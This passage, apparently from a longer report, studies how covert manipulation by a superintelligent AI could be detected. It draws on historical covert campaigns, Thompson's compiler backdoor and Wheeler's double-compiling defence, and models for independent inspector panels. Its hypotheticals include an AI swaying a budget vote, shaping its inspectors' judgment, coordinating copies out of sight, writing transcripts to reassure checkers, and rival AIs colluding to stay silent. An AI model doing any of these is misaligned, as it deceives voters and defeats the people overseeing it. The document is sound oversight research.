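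Measuring suspicion would not take huge groups. Suppose 3% of people with the honest assistant complained of a hidden motive and 8% of those with the secretive one did. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, the number of people needed in each group would be about

n = 7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.05² ≈ 320

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Detecting a one-point shift in an evenly divided opinion took 39,200.

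Researchers should repeat the experiment with several models of increasing ability. Suppose complaints about the secretive assistant fell from 8% with the weakest model to 5% and then 4%, while complaints about the honest one stayed at 3%. Checkers should then expect complaints to be nearly useless for detecting manipulation by a superintelligent AI. If complaints about the secretive assistant stayed at 8%, they would be worth collecting, at least for AIs no more capable than those tested.

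## How covert persuasion campaigns came to light

After an experiment on hidden influence, researchers usually tell participants what happened, but covert persuasion outside the laboratory stays hidden unless someone discovers it. If it usually came to light within a few years, checkers could miss an AI's manipulation at first and someone would probably still expose it in time to act. If it often stays hidden for decades, the AI could sway a budget vote and many other decisions before anyone knew.

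The seven campaigns in the table differ widely in who ran them and why. Each exposure date is when evidence that was hard to deny first became public, in several cases after years of rumour.

| Campaign | Start | Exposure | Years between | Who revealed it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA funding of the Congress for Cultural Freedom | 1950 | 1967 | 17 | Journalists, with an insider's help | Tax records, then a former official's article |
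| COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret action against political groups | 1956 | 1971–73 | 15–17 | Burglars, then a reporter | Stolen files, then files released after a lawsuit |
| The tobacco industry's campaign of doubt about smoking | 1954 | 1994 | 40 | A law firm's employee, then courts | Internal company papers |
| The sugar industry's funding of heart research | Mid-1960s | 2016 | About 50 | A researcher | Letters in library archives |
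| The Soviet claim that AIDS was an American weapon | 1983 | 1992 | 9 | Russia's foreign intelligence chief | A confession, then files in Bulgaria |
| The Internet Research Agency's American campaign | 2014 | 2017 | 3 | Facebook and US investigators | Account and payment records |
| The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit | November 2024 | April 2025 | Under 1 | The researchers | Their own message to moderators |

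The tobacco companies publicly claimed that nobody had proved smoking harmful, but they hid how much they knew. In the 1980s, people suing them obtained about 1.7 million pages of documents. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) describes one of those cases as the first real glimpse inside the industry. About 4,000 pages that came out in 1994 caused a much bigger sensation. Merrell Williams, who had sorted papers for a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied them, and he knew which ones mattered. Minnesota then insisted on full disclosure in its own lawsuit, and a court order of May 1998 set up a public depository, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail*.

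The sugar industry's funding of research stayed secret longest, although the evidence was in public archives. A trade association paid Harvard scientists the equivalent of $48,000 in 2016 dollars to review research on diet and heart disease, and a leading medical journal published the review in 1967 (Nestle, 2016, *Sugar industry funding of research, 1967 style*). Cristin Kearns, a dentist turned researcher, learned of the payment from boxes of letters in the basement of a Harvard library, according to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in 2018 that such funding was normal in the 1960s and that the scientists already held the views they published. The letters are therefore stronger evidence that the sponsor was hidden than that its money changed the scientists' conclusions.

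Soviet intelligence spread its AIDS story through other people's newspapers. An Indian paper, the *Patriot*, printed it in July 1983, and a Moscow weekly repeated the claim in October 1985, citing that article, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023). American officials publicly blamed Moscow within a few years, but they would have denied the story even if it were true. In 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the campaign, according to Historical Blindness' *InfeKtion*. The earliest conclusive document found so far is a KGB message from September 1985, held in the files of Bulgaria's former secret police. The KGB's own foreign intelligence archive has never been open to researchers, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*.

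The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to pose as ordinary people online. Russian journalists exposed the company in 2013, and former employees later described their work, yet its American campaign ran through the 2016 election. Facebook traced about 3,000 advertisements to it in 2017. In an email quoted in the 2018 American indictment, an employee wrote of her posts that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people." Evidently, knowing that an organisation manipulates people is not enough to identify which messages come from it.

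### The money behind the Congress for Cultural Freedom

The Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist intellectuals founded in Berlin in 1950, held conferences and backed magazines such as *Encounter* in London. The CIA secretly funded it through charitable foundations, some real and some existing only on paper. Most of its writers believed what they wrote. The CIA exerted influence mainly by choosing which voices to support, much as an AI can by choosing which true facts to mention.

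The Congress for Cultural Freedom sometimes criticised the United States. In 1953 it asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who faced execution for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. According to the CIA's declassified official history, Michael Josselson, the CIA agent who ran the Congress, thought such statements did no harm and improved its reputation for integrity, though he also seems to have been sincere. When the *New York Times* reported a link to the CIA in April 1966, four prominent supporters wrote to the paper to vouch for the Congress's independence. Persuasion's *The Long War of Ideas* recounts that they cited its public criticism of American policy. An AI that let ministers reject its plan to repaint the trains would similarly be creating an appearance of independence without giving up anything important.

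The CIA's secret funding began to come to light when Wright Patman, a congressman, investigated tax-exempt foundations. In August 1964 he asked the CIA about one of them, the J. M. Kaplan Fund. The agency promised him more information but never sent it. He then announced publicly that the fund had passed on CIA money, and named eight other bodies that had contributed to the fund.

Reporters could then trace the money through the foundations' public tax returns. Some foundations had filled theirs in wrongly and revealed their donors. According to the CIA history, the magazine *Ramparts* matched the sums foundations received with the sums they gave away. In 1964 the Rabb Foundation received $6,000 from one of the bodies Patman had named, and it gave the National Student Association $6,000 to pay off a debt. It also received $15,000 from another suspicious foundation and soon passed the same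 amount to the Farfield Foundation, the Congress's official patron. An internal CIA study of October 1966 found that the agency's grants were easy to spot because they were unusually large and concentrated in international activities, a minor field for American foundations.

*Ramparts* also had help from insiders. In March 1966 Philip Sherburne, the student association's president, broke his secrecy oath and told a colleague, Michael Wood, about the association's ties to the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Spying on Students*. Wood sent the magazine a 50-page letter, which led to a two-month investigation, Time reported. The story appeared in February 1967. Within a week, other reporters tracing the same foundations had exposed CIA support for dozens of organisations. That May Thomas Braden, a former CIA official, revealed in an article that the agency had placed agents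 in the Congress's secretariat and at *Encounter*.

Wood's letter alone would have exposed one student group, and the tax returns had been available for years without anyone making much of them. The CIA was also careless. It divided knowledge among its officers so strictly that nobody understood how much was already in public files until it was too late to repair the damage. A superintelligent AI would probably avoid this mistake by checking the public files first.

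### A burglary at the FBI

COINTELPRO was a set of FBI programmes against American political groups, including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, and civil rights and antiwar organisations. Agents planted newspaper articles, sent anonymous letters to members' spouses, had informants start arguments at meetings, and spread false rumours that loyal members were police informers. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, reported in *COINTELPRO* (1976) that the FBI approved 2,370 actions between 1956 and 1971, or about 13 a month.

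Many peace activists suspected that spies were attending their meetings. William Davidon, a fellow campaigner, at first thought they were paranoid, according to a Spyscape podcast. By 1970 he believed them but had no proof. Monthly Review's *How We Found Out About COINTELPRO* describes how he and seven others broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971. They took more than 1,000 documents, according to WHYY's *How to break into the FBI*.

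The name of a fifteen-year programme became public because one small office had kept a routing slip and a reporter read it closely. The slip, on one of the documents, was marked "COINTELPRO—New Left". Carl Stern of NBC News noticed the phrase a year later and asked the Justice Department for the files. Eddington recounts that the department put him off for nearly a year, so he sued. Stern broadcast the story in December 1973, more than two and a half years after the burglary.

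The FBI officially ended the programmes in April 1971, seven weeks after the burglary, "for security reasons". The Church Committee found that many illegal or abusive intelligence operations stopped only after the press or Congress exposed them or threatened to. The risk of exposure can therefore restrain a covert campaign before the public knows about it, but it does not always work quickly. The CIA kept its funding network going for more than two years after Patman's announcement, and one of its officers later explained that they had loved what they were doing.

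Even after the exposure, nobody could be sure they had found everything. The FBI first told the committee that it knew of no similar action since April 1971. It then found two cases, and the committee found a third. A complete search would have covered more than 500,000 case files. At half an hour per file, that would have taken one person about 125 years of full-time work.

### AI accounts on Reddit

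The Zurich experiment is the case in the table that most resembles manipulation by an AI. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that researchers secretly posted AI-written replies from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments in the forum, which had 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. In some comments, the AI posed as a survivor of sexual assault or as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

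The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. Human commenters choose which posts to answer, so the comparison is rough. The false identities are stronger evidence of manipulation than the success rate, because readers had no way of knowing that the personal stories were invented and so could not discount them.

Members of the forum found out because the researchers told its moderators. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its automatic spam filters had hidden 21 of the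 34 accounts, as the website Administrata notes in a repost of earlier reporting, but they did not alert anyone to what those accounts had in common.

The short delay shows little about how soon outsiders would have discovered the experiment. Scientists normally want to publish their results, but a manipulator who didn't want to publish could have stopped in March and said nothing.

Outsiders have detected some AI-assisted campaigns from technical records. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its Claude model to run more than 100 false personas on Facebook and X, and to decide when each should comment, like or share. Anthropic could see this because it ran the model and had access to records of how customers used it, which the people who received the comments did not.

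### Did the targets notice?

The targets of covert influence sometimes notice it. Davidon belonged to the antiwar movement that the FBI was trying to disrupt, and he organised the burglary because he and others had become suspicious. Communist Party leaders worried about the anonymous literature their members were receiving by post, according to an FBI briefing paper reproduced by the Church Committee, although the FBI had carefully hidden that it was the sender. Doctors and health campaigners also accused the tobacco companies of misleading people long before they could prove what the companies knew.

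Rumours about the Congress for Cultural Freedom were so common that Norman Podhoretz, a candidate for an editor's job at *Encounter* in 1958, thought everyone had heard them. He was inclined to think the story a romantic fantasy, and he saw no point in asking because anyone who knew the truth would have had to deny it. The CIA history quotes Walter Laqueur, who edited another of the Congress's magazines, as later writing that he had not known, "nor did I try very hard to find out". He thought the cause mattered more than whether the rumours were true. People who are happy with hospitals run by an AI might likewise not try very hard to find out whether it is manipulating them.

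So in at least three of the seven cases, some people suspected roughly the right culprit years before anyone had proof. Most were activists, editors and specialists close to the campaign. Ordinary readers of the Harvard review or the Indian newspaper had much less evidence, and the Zurich researchers reported that forum members never raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. This fits the experiments in which most people missed the influence but a minority noticed it.

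Even among political activists, many targets learned late or never that they had been targeted. In April 1976, five years after COINTELPRO officially ended, the Justice Department set up a committee to notify people whom the FBI might have harmed and who did not already know. Suspicion helped people decide where to look, but it did not settle any of the seven cases without documents, records or a confession.

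### Campaigns that nobody has found

The median delay in the table is about 16 years. A checker might be tempted to infer that covert campaigns usually come to light in about that time. But everything in the table has come to light, since nobody can list a campaign that remains secret. If h similar campaigns are still hidden, the proportion exposed is

7 / (7 + h)

The exposure rate would be 50% if 7 campaigns stayed hidden and 1% if 693 did. The delays in the table would be the same in both cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often campaigns are exposed.

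The recent cases also came out faster, but that could be because the slower exposures haven't happened yet, rather than because secrets have become harder to keep. Suppose that 100 campaigns begin every year, that one from each year's group is exposed in each of the next 50 years, and that the other 50 never are. By 2026, 50 campaigns from 1954 have been exposed, after an average of 25.5 years. Only 12 from 2014 have been exposed, after an average of 6.5 years, even though secrets were no harder to keep.

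Famous cases are unusual in other ways. Campaigns by large organisations leave more documents, so researchers are more likely to find them. Historians would seldom record a campaign that its targets saw through on the first day, so the table may understate how often people notice.

Researchers could better estimate how often covert campaigns are exposed by using an archive that opened for reasons unrelated to any particular campaign, as much of East Germany's did after 1989. They could list every covert campaign in the files and count how many the public already knew about before the archive opened. If the public had known about 12 out of 80, the exposure rate would be 15%. This count would still miss campaigns whose records no longer exist, and East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files.

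This uncertainty limits what a checker can learn from the absence of a scandal. Suppose she starts with a 10% estimate that the AI is manipulative, and assumes that an honest AI would never be wrongly exposed. If 30% of manipulative AIs would be caught within twenty years, two quiet decades should lower her estimate to about 7%:

(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.07

If only 5% of campaigns would be caught, her estimate should fall to about 9.5%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for human campaigns, let alone for a superintelligent AI.

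### Which routes would remain for a superintelligent AI?

Most past routes to exposure depended on things that human organisations need, such as staff, money and paperwork. The table covers whether each route would still work against a superintelligent AI.

| Route | Where it helped | With a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | CIA funding, tobacco | Only if it uses human helpers, or other AIs willing to inform on it |
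| Stolen or leaked papers | COINTELPRO, tobacco | Only if it keeps readable plans where someone can reach them |
| Court disclosure | Tobacco, COINTELPRO | Only if it obeys courts or humans hold the records |
| Money trails | CIA funding, Internet Research Agency | Few payments, but perhaps unusual use of computing |
| Archives | Sugar, AIDS story | Only if someone else keeps copies |
| Technical traces | Internet Research Agency, the operation using Claude | Possible if humans control some of the equipment |
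| Self-disclosure | Zurich, AIDS story, Braden's article | Possible if it gains by confessing |
| Accusations by rivals | AIDS story | Possible if other AIs can observe it and want to expose it |

Losing human accomplices would make a large difference. Suppose 50 people know about a campaign, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within twenty years is

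1 − 0.998^(50 × 20) ≈ 0.86

With five people, the chance that someone talks is about 18%. Real insiders don't act independently, since they share loyalties and fears, but each additional person still makes a leak more likely. An AI that needed no accomplices would not face this risk.

An AI might also not need paperwork to run a covert campaign. The journalist Seth Rosenfeld told KQED that the FBI of that period wrote almost everything down. It had to instruct dozens of field offices, which is why a burglary at a minor one could reveal a national programme. An AI holding millions of conversations at once might also need to coordinate its copies, and if it sent them instructions, any data centre might hold a revealing message. But the copies might reach the same plan without communicating, or exchange information in a form that people could not read.

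Computing records could partly replace financial records as a way to detect covert persuasion. CIA grants stood out because they were too large for their field, and an AI's use of computing might stand out in the same way. Suppose an AI uses about two seconds of computing on a typical question about trains, and also on a question about its own powers from someone who has emigrated. If it uses forty seconds when an undecided voter asks the same question about its powers, a checker would have reason to ask what the extra thirty-eight seconds were for. Humans would need to control how computing is measured, and the records might not reveal manipulation that takes little extra computing.

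Rival AIs are perhaps the most promising new way to expose manipulation, because they might recognise techniques that no human would. But a rival may have its own reasons to make an accusation, as the American government did when it blamed Moscow for the AIDS story. It might also invent evidence, or agree to keep quiet in return for a favour. An accusation would be much more useful if it pointed to records that humans could check, as Patman's list of foundations did.

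### Keeping the routes open

The parties to an agreement could try to preserve some of these routes in advance by requiring the AI to deposit its records with several institutions in different countries, in a form that nobody could alter. Outside copies matter because the organisation that ran a campaign may never open its own files. Historians, for example, got the KGB's message about AIDS from Bulgaria.

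The archive should open on a fixed schedule rather than only after a scandal. If investigators could read each year's records after five years, they could have read the first 15 years of records by the budget vote in year 20. With a shorter delay, they would catch manipulation sooner, but the AI would also get earlier warning of what they were finding. The investigators should search the records themselves, since the FBI kept missing things when it searched its own files. They would need software to search so many records, and the AI should not supply it.

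Informants need legal protection before anyone knows what they will reveal. Sherburne had to break an oath to tell Wood about the CIA, and Brown & Williamson took Williams to court over the papers he had copied. The agreement could cancel any duty of secrecy that would stop a person from reporting suspected manipulation to the inspectors. The inspectors could also pay for reports, but only for evidence they could confirm, because large rewards would attract false reports. The agreement could extend the same offer to AIs that worked with the superintelligent one.

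Many useful informants would not know they had anything to reveal. When the AI introduced Piet to people who shared its preferred view, each of them may have thought it was just helping him make friends. One such introduction would mean nothing, but if forty people in the same town reported that the AI had introduced them to undecided voters in the month before the budget vote, inspectors could compare the reports, much as the *Ramparts* reporters compared two payments of $6,000. The agreement should provide one place where people can send small observations, and let a modest number of similar reports trigger an inspection. People who suspected a campaign could then find out whether they were right without having to break into an office as Davidon did.

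## Can the checkers be kept free of manipulation?

Every method of checking ends with a person, or a machine that people trust, deciding what the evidence means. In a country that has lived with a superintelligent AI for twenty years, a person inspecting the AI has probably been taught by it at school and read books it recommended. She may be a compromised verifier, a checker whose judgment the AI has shaped.

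A second inspector could examine the first, but he grew up with the same AI, so a third would have to examine him. The Roman poet Juvenal complained that husbands gained nothing by putting their wives under guard, because nobody could trust the guards. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) points out that adding guards to watch the guards leads to an infinite regress, and that the number of available guards is usually limited.

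Hurwicz thinks societies often escape this regress in practice. Some rules need no guard. For example, a car park can have a device that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Other rules work because some officials are honest and have enough power or respect to restrain the officials below them. Elections can help even where such officials are scarce.

These safeguards work better against bribery than against manipulation. A bribed guard knows he took the money, but a manipulated inspector may be honest and sincerely report that the AI has behaved well. Choosing inspectors for their integrity would therefore not exclude those who had been manipulated. Elections would not help much either if the AI had also influenced the voters. Physical devices are more promising, because a machine that writes records to a disc nobody can erase will do so whatever people believe. However,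 someone still has to read the records, and that person could be manipulated.

### Vouching for one's own judgment

If the inspector examined her own reasoning and concluded that it was sound, she would be using her judgment to test that same judgment. Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity, a term from Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986).

Alston's main example is eyesight. Suppose you say there is a goldfinch outside the window, and he wants to know whether you see reliably. He can look for himself, but then he relies on eyesight too. He can install a camera, but somebody has to look at the photographs, or at whatever instrument reads them. Asking more observers is also circular, because he needs his senses to learn what they report. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability depends on premises from that source.

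He thinks such arguments have some value. If eyesight is in fact reliable, someone who tests it by looking can end up with a justified belief that it is. But she can't use the test to persuade people who doubt eyesight, because they will also doubt her observations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports a similar point from Michael Bergmann, that a person who already has a reason to distrust a source cannot remove the doubt by consulting it. An inspector who knows that the AI taught her already has such a reason.

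The same entry describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who has never tested her car's fuel gauge. Whenever it reads full, she notes that it reads full and that the tank is full. She soon has a perfect record of agreement between the gauge and the tank, but everything she recorded about the tank came from the gauge.

Roxanne's fuel gauge is not a basic source, because she could also check the fuel level by putting a stick in the tank. An inspector's judgment isn't basic either if it can be tested against something the AI hasn't influenced, such as an old document or a person from elsewhere. The regress is therefore most serious if the AI has influenced everything that anyone could use as a test.

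### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Computer security has a well-studied version of this problem. A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into the binary code a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, so programmers normally use an existing compiler to build a new one.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to corrupt a compiler without leaving any trace in its source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was translating a compiler and inserted both alterations into the new one. He compiled the altered source once,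 installed the resulting binary and deleted the alterations from the source. Anyone who then used this binary to rebuild the compiler from the clean source would get another corrupt compiler.

Thompson also gave a harmless example of a compiler that contains information missing from its source code. To add a symbol for the vertical tab to a compiler, a programmer has to specify once that the symbol means character number 11. After that, the source code can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the compiler already contains the number.

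People can pass on habits in much the same way. Suppose the AI persuaded the first teachers at a school for inspectors that the timing of its remarks was never worth investigating. The school's manual doesn't mention timing, but trainees learn from their teachers to ignore it, and some of them go on to teach the next class. Twenty years later, nobody remembers where the habit came from, and an outsider who read the manual would find nothing wrong.

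Thompson tried his attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the group noticed something odd because the compiler grew by one byte every time they rebuilt it. Thompson had made a mistake that a more careful attacker would have tested for. The group experimented until they broke the attack, though Thompson was not sure they ever understood what it was.

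### Comparing results from an independent compiler

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) presents a way to detect the attack, building on a suggestion Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The method requires a different compiler that can compile the same source code.

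1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the suspect itself, and confirm that this reproduces the suspect exactly. A corrupt compiler passes this step, because it reproduces its own corruption, but the step shows that the process is repeatable.
2. Compile the same source code with the independent compiler. The result, X, will differ from the suspect in its binary code, because the two compilers translate differently. If the source code is a true description of the suspect, X will nevertheless behave like it.
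3. Use X to compile the source code again, which gives Y.
4. Compare Y with the suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect contains no hidden code, X and the suspect follow the same instructions, so they must turn the same source code into the same binary, and Y will match the suspect exactly. But suppose the suspect contains 4,000 bytes of hidden code. The independent compiler doesn't insert those bytes, so neither X nor Y contains them, and Y doesn't match the suspect.

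Wheeler notes that the independent compiler can be very slow, and even malicious, as long as it doesn't interfere with this particular test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in coordinated ways, but the defender can choose the independent one after the attack has taken place. Wheeler later formally proved the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, one of which was deliberately corrupt.

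A match shows only that the source code accounts for the whole binary. The source code may still contain something harmful, which someone has to find by reading it. A mismatch does not prove an attack, because it could also come from a defect in the independent compiler.

### What would an independent human checker be?

The closest human equivalent of an independent compiler is probably someone who learned to judge evidence without the AI's help. She might come from a country that never used it or a community that avoided it. She would not need broad expertise, just as the compiler only has to translate one program. An inspector who works slowly and knows nothing about hospitals can still check whether the AI told voters about its forecasting errors.

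The school for inspectors could be tested in roughly Wheeler's way. The country gives its manual to foreign teachers, who train a new class from it. The new class and the existing inspectors then read the same 400 conversations and mark those that breach the agreement. Suppose the existing inspectors mark 20 and the new class marks 60. The country then has different foreign teachers train another class, which marks 55. Because the two new classes roughly agree and the existing inspectors differ sharply from both, the existing inspectors may well have learned something that isn't in the manual. If most of the disputed conversations include a remark the AI made when someone was tired, the existing inspectors may have learned to overlook such remarks.

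Wheeler needs a second compilation because two honest compilers produce different binaries. The country does not need a matching second round of training, because it is comparing the inspectors' decisions rather than their brains.

The comparison is much less exact than Wheeler's, though. People's answers vary from one day to the next, as they did in the experiment on kidney transplants, so the country has to expect honest inspectors to disagree sometimes. The foreign teachers may also dislike AI and teach their students to see breaches where there are none. And if the AI helped to write the manual, all three classes could share the same blind spot, as compilers do when the flaw is in the source code.

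### Why independence matters more than numbers

A country that can't find one perfectly independent checker might appoint several imperfect ones. Suppose it has five panels of inspectors, and each has a 20% chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are compromised is

0.2^5 = 0.00032, or 0.032%

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that some shared cause has compromised every panel at once. For example, all five may rely on the same software to summarise transcripts. The chance that all are compromised becomes

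0.10 + 0.90 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003

or about 10%, more than 300 times as high. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of panels.

| Panels | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 10% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 1.03% | 10.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Three panels with a 1% chance of a shared cause of failure are much safer than ten with a 10% chance. Going from five panels to ten adds almost no safety unless the country first deals with whatever the panels have in common.

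Wheeler's method has run into this problem in practice. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can build a whole operating system, rebuilt Mes on three different systems and got identical results each time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because all three systems used versions of the same compiler, GCC, and shared many other components.

Panels could share more than software. The same minister may have appointed them, or they may read the same newspaper. One way to look for a common weakness is to plant examples of manipulation among the real conversations. If five panels each miss 20% of the planted examples, and their misses are independent, all five should miss the same example only about once in 3,000. If they all miss the same 40 out of 1,000, they have a weakness in common. Those 40 may simply have been hard to spot, but even then, five favourable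 reports are weaker evidence than they seem. The test can't reveal a shared weakness to tactics that no human has thought of.

The figures also assume that the country acts whenever a single panel objects. If it follows the majority instead, manipulation succeeds whenever at least three of the five panels are compromised, which has a probability of about 5.8% even without a shared cause. However, if each panel has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest AI, a country that acts on a single objection will act on a false accusation about 23% of the time. Requiring two objections reduces this to about 2.3%, but raises the chance of having too few uncompromised panels from 0.032% to about 0.7%. A sensible compromise might be to investigate after one objection and penalise the AI only if the investigation finds evidence.

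### Records sealed before the AI arrived

A document written before anyone had contact with the AI can't contain anything the AI put there. Wheeler makes the same argument for using old compilers, which are unlikely to contain hidden code aimed at a program that did not yet exist. He adds that this works only if the defender can show that the old copy is genuine. He recommends protected originals and several kinds of cryptographic hash, in case someone breaks one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Against a superintelligent AI, the country should probably keep paper copies abroad too.

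Sealed records could test the inspectors as well as the AI. Before the AI starts work, 100 people judge imaginary cases, such as whether an adviser may remind a tired person of her old failures, and their answers are sealed. Suppose 80 say no to that example. In the twentieth year, 100 inspectors judge the same cases without seeing the earlier answers, and only 30 say no. Even a compromised verifier could count those answers correctly, and the count would show that standards had changed a great deal.

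Sealed records of the founders' cases would not show whether a change in inspectors' judgment was legitimate. The cases will also become dated, and if inspectors have to interpret them, their own judgment comes back into the process. Sealed records are therefore most useful for narrow questions that leave little room for interpretation.

### Rotating and isolated panels

An AI can influence a panel of inspectors more easily if it has years to study them. Suppose it has a 5% chance of compromising an inspector in each year that she serves. The chance that she has been compromised is about 40% after ten years, compared with just under 10% after two. Short terms help less if the AI also influences people before they become inspectors. If 30% of new inspectors are already compromised because they grew up with the AI, the chance is about 58% after ten years and 37% after two, so most of the risk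 remains even with two-year terms.

Rotation also leaves panels with less experience. New inspectors would depend on permanent staff to explain the job, so an AI that had influenced the staff could influence every panel through them. The country could reduce this risk by having a small group of former inspectors from different panels train each new panel, though these trainers would pass on their own habits too.

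Drawing the panels by lot after the AI has handed over its records for the year would help, because the AI could then not tailor those records to the particular people who would read them. The defender in Wheeler's scheme has a similar advantage, since they can choose a compiler after the attacker has finished.

Wheeler also recommends running the test on isolated machines that the defender has rebuilt from trustworthy copies. Human checkers can't be rebuilt this way, and isolating them for years would harm their moral development and leave them ignorant of the society they were judging. Isolating a panel for only a month would avoid most of that harm, but its members would still hold whatever the AI had already taught them.

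Even a panel that had lived apart from birth would have to read something about the AI's conduct. A superintelligent AI could anticipate that inspectors might read its full transcripts, and write its remarks to reassure them as well as the voters. Other people could reduce the transcripts to simple counts before the panel saw them, such as how often the AI mentioned its own errors to each group of voters. The panel would be safer but would miss anything the counts left out, and someone would have to check the people who did the counting.

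### Rival AIs as checkers

Rival AIs might spot manipulation that human checkers miss, but they would have to be independent too. A related idea, raised in a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, is to have simulated copies of a human researcher do safety research and gradually hand over to more capable successors. The copies could be made to differ, so that they would tend to go wrong in different ways and could notice and correct each other's errors.

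The same discussion raises the objection that the copies might be faking good intentions from the start. Diversity would not help then, because every copy would have the same thing to hide. AIs from rival companies would differ more than copies of one person do, but they may still have learned from largely the same books and websites, or from each other's answers, so they could agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, as the three versions of GCC could.

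Rival AIs might also agree to keep quiet about each other's manipulation. Hurwicz observes that someone who normally obeys the law may find it unprofitable to do so if everyone else is breaking it. An honest AI among colluding ones could be in that position, especially if the others could retaliate with false accusations.

If rivals were paid for evidence that people can confirm, as the agreement might pay human informants, a rival that withheld such evidence would forgo the payment. Finding twelve revealing conversations among a billion may take a superintelligence, but once a rival has pointed them out, an ordinary inspector can read them in an afternoon. She should read other conversations as well, since a rival could create a false impression by selecting true examples. A rival's statement that it found no breach would be much weaker evidence, because she cannot easily check how hard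 it looked.

The country could also use a weaker AI whose workings people understood better. It would miss more manipulation, but it would be harder for the superintelligent AI to bargain with, and inspectors could examine it more thoroughly. Its makers would have to build it without the superintelligent AI's help. Otherwise it might inherit the habits it was supposed to detect, as a new compiler can inherit Thompson's hidden code from the compiler used to build it.

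### Idealised humans in a safe setting

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested relying on what people would conclude if they could think for as long as they liked, in a safe place, without anyone trying to manipulate them, rather than on their actual judgment. Christiano also hopes to separate deliberation from competition more generally. AIs would compete for money and power on people's behalf and shield them from the competition while people worked out what they wanted.

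If such people could review the budget vote, they would avoid much of the pressure that affects real inspectors. Christiano points out that they could also choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, so they could learn about life with the AI when they felt ready.

Nobody can consult these idealised people. In one version of the idea, they are detailed computer simulations of human brains living in a virtual world, which would take an enormous amount of computing. A method that needs less computing is to have an AI predict what they would say. But if the superintelligent AI makes the prediction, the inspector is again asking it whether it has behaved well. The philosopher Thomas Reid, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it ridiculous to judge a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest. If a different AI makes the prediction, its makers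 have to show that it is accurate without any real idealised people to compare it with.

The simulated people could also go wrong. They might realize they were probably in a simulation and start acting in their own interests, which might differ from those of the country they were supposed to help. They might also drift into a shared error without outsiders to correct them. Participants in the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition* disagree about how likely this is for sheltered groups in general. The pessimistic view is that nearly every group would eventually go wrong, and that only competition between groups makes progress possible. The reply is that there is little evidence that such permanent decline would be widespread.

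Even a correct verdict would have to convince real people. A small group whose members trust each other may reason well in private, but outsiders who fear manipulation have no good way to tell its honest conclusions from propaganda. A country of twenty million voters would have the same problem with a message from a simulated panel. The simulated panel may be more useful as a standard for designing real panels, whose members could have ample time, no money worries and control over what they read and when.

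### Certainty and deterrence

None of these arrangements ends the regress completely. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list exchange named after Wheeler's dissertation, Evron (2009) told Wheeler that the chain of trust never ends, because anyone who uses an independent compiler has to trust that compiler too. Wheeler agreed that people must eventually accept some components as trustworthy enough, but he denied that this was blind faith, because they would have run a test that could have failed.

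If verification required certainty, arms treaties would fail the test too, because inspectors can never prove that a country has no hidden missile. Hurwicz uses a more practical standard, under which enforcement succeeds if breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, even though people could still break them.

This standard can be applied to the budget vote. Suppose winning the vote by manipulation is worth 1 unit to the AI, and exposure would cost it 4 units in lost rights and computing time. If the chance of exposure is p, its expected gain from manipulation is

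(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

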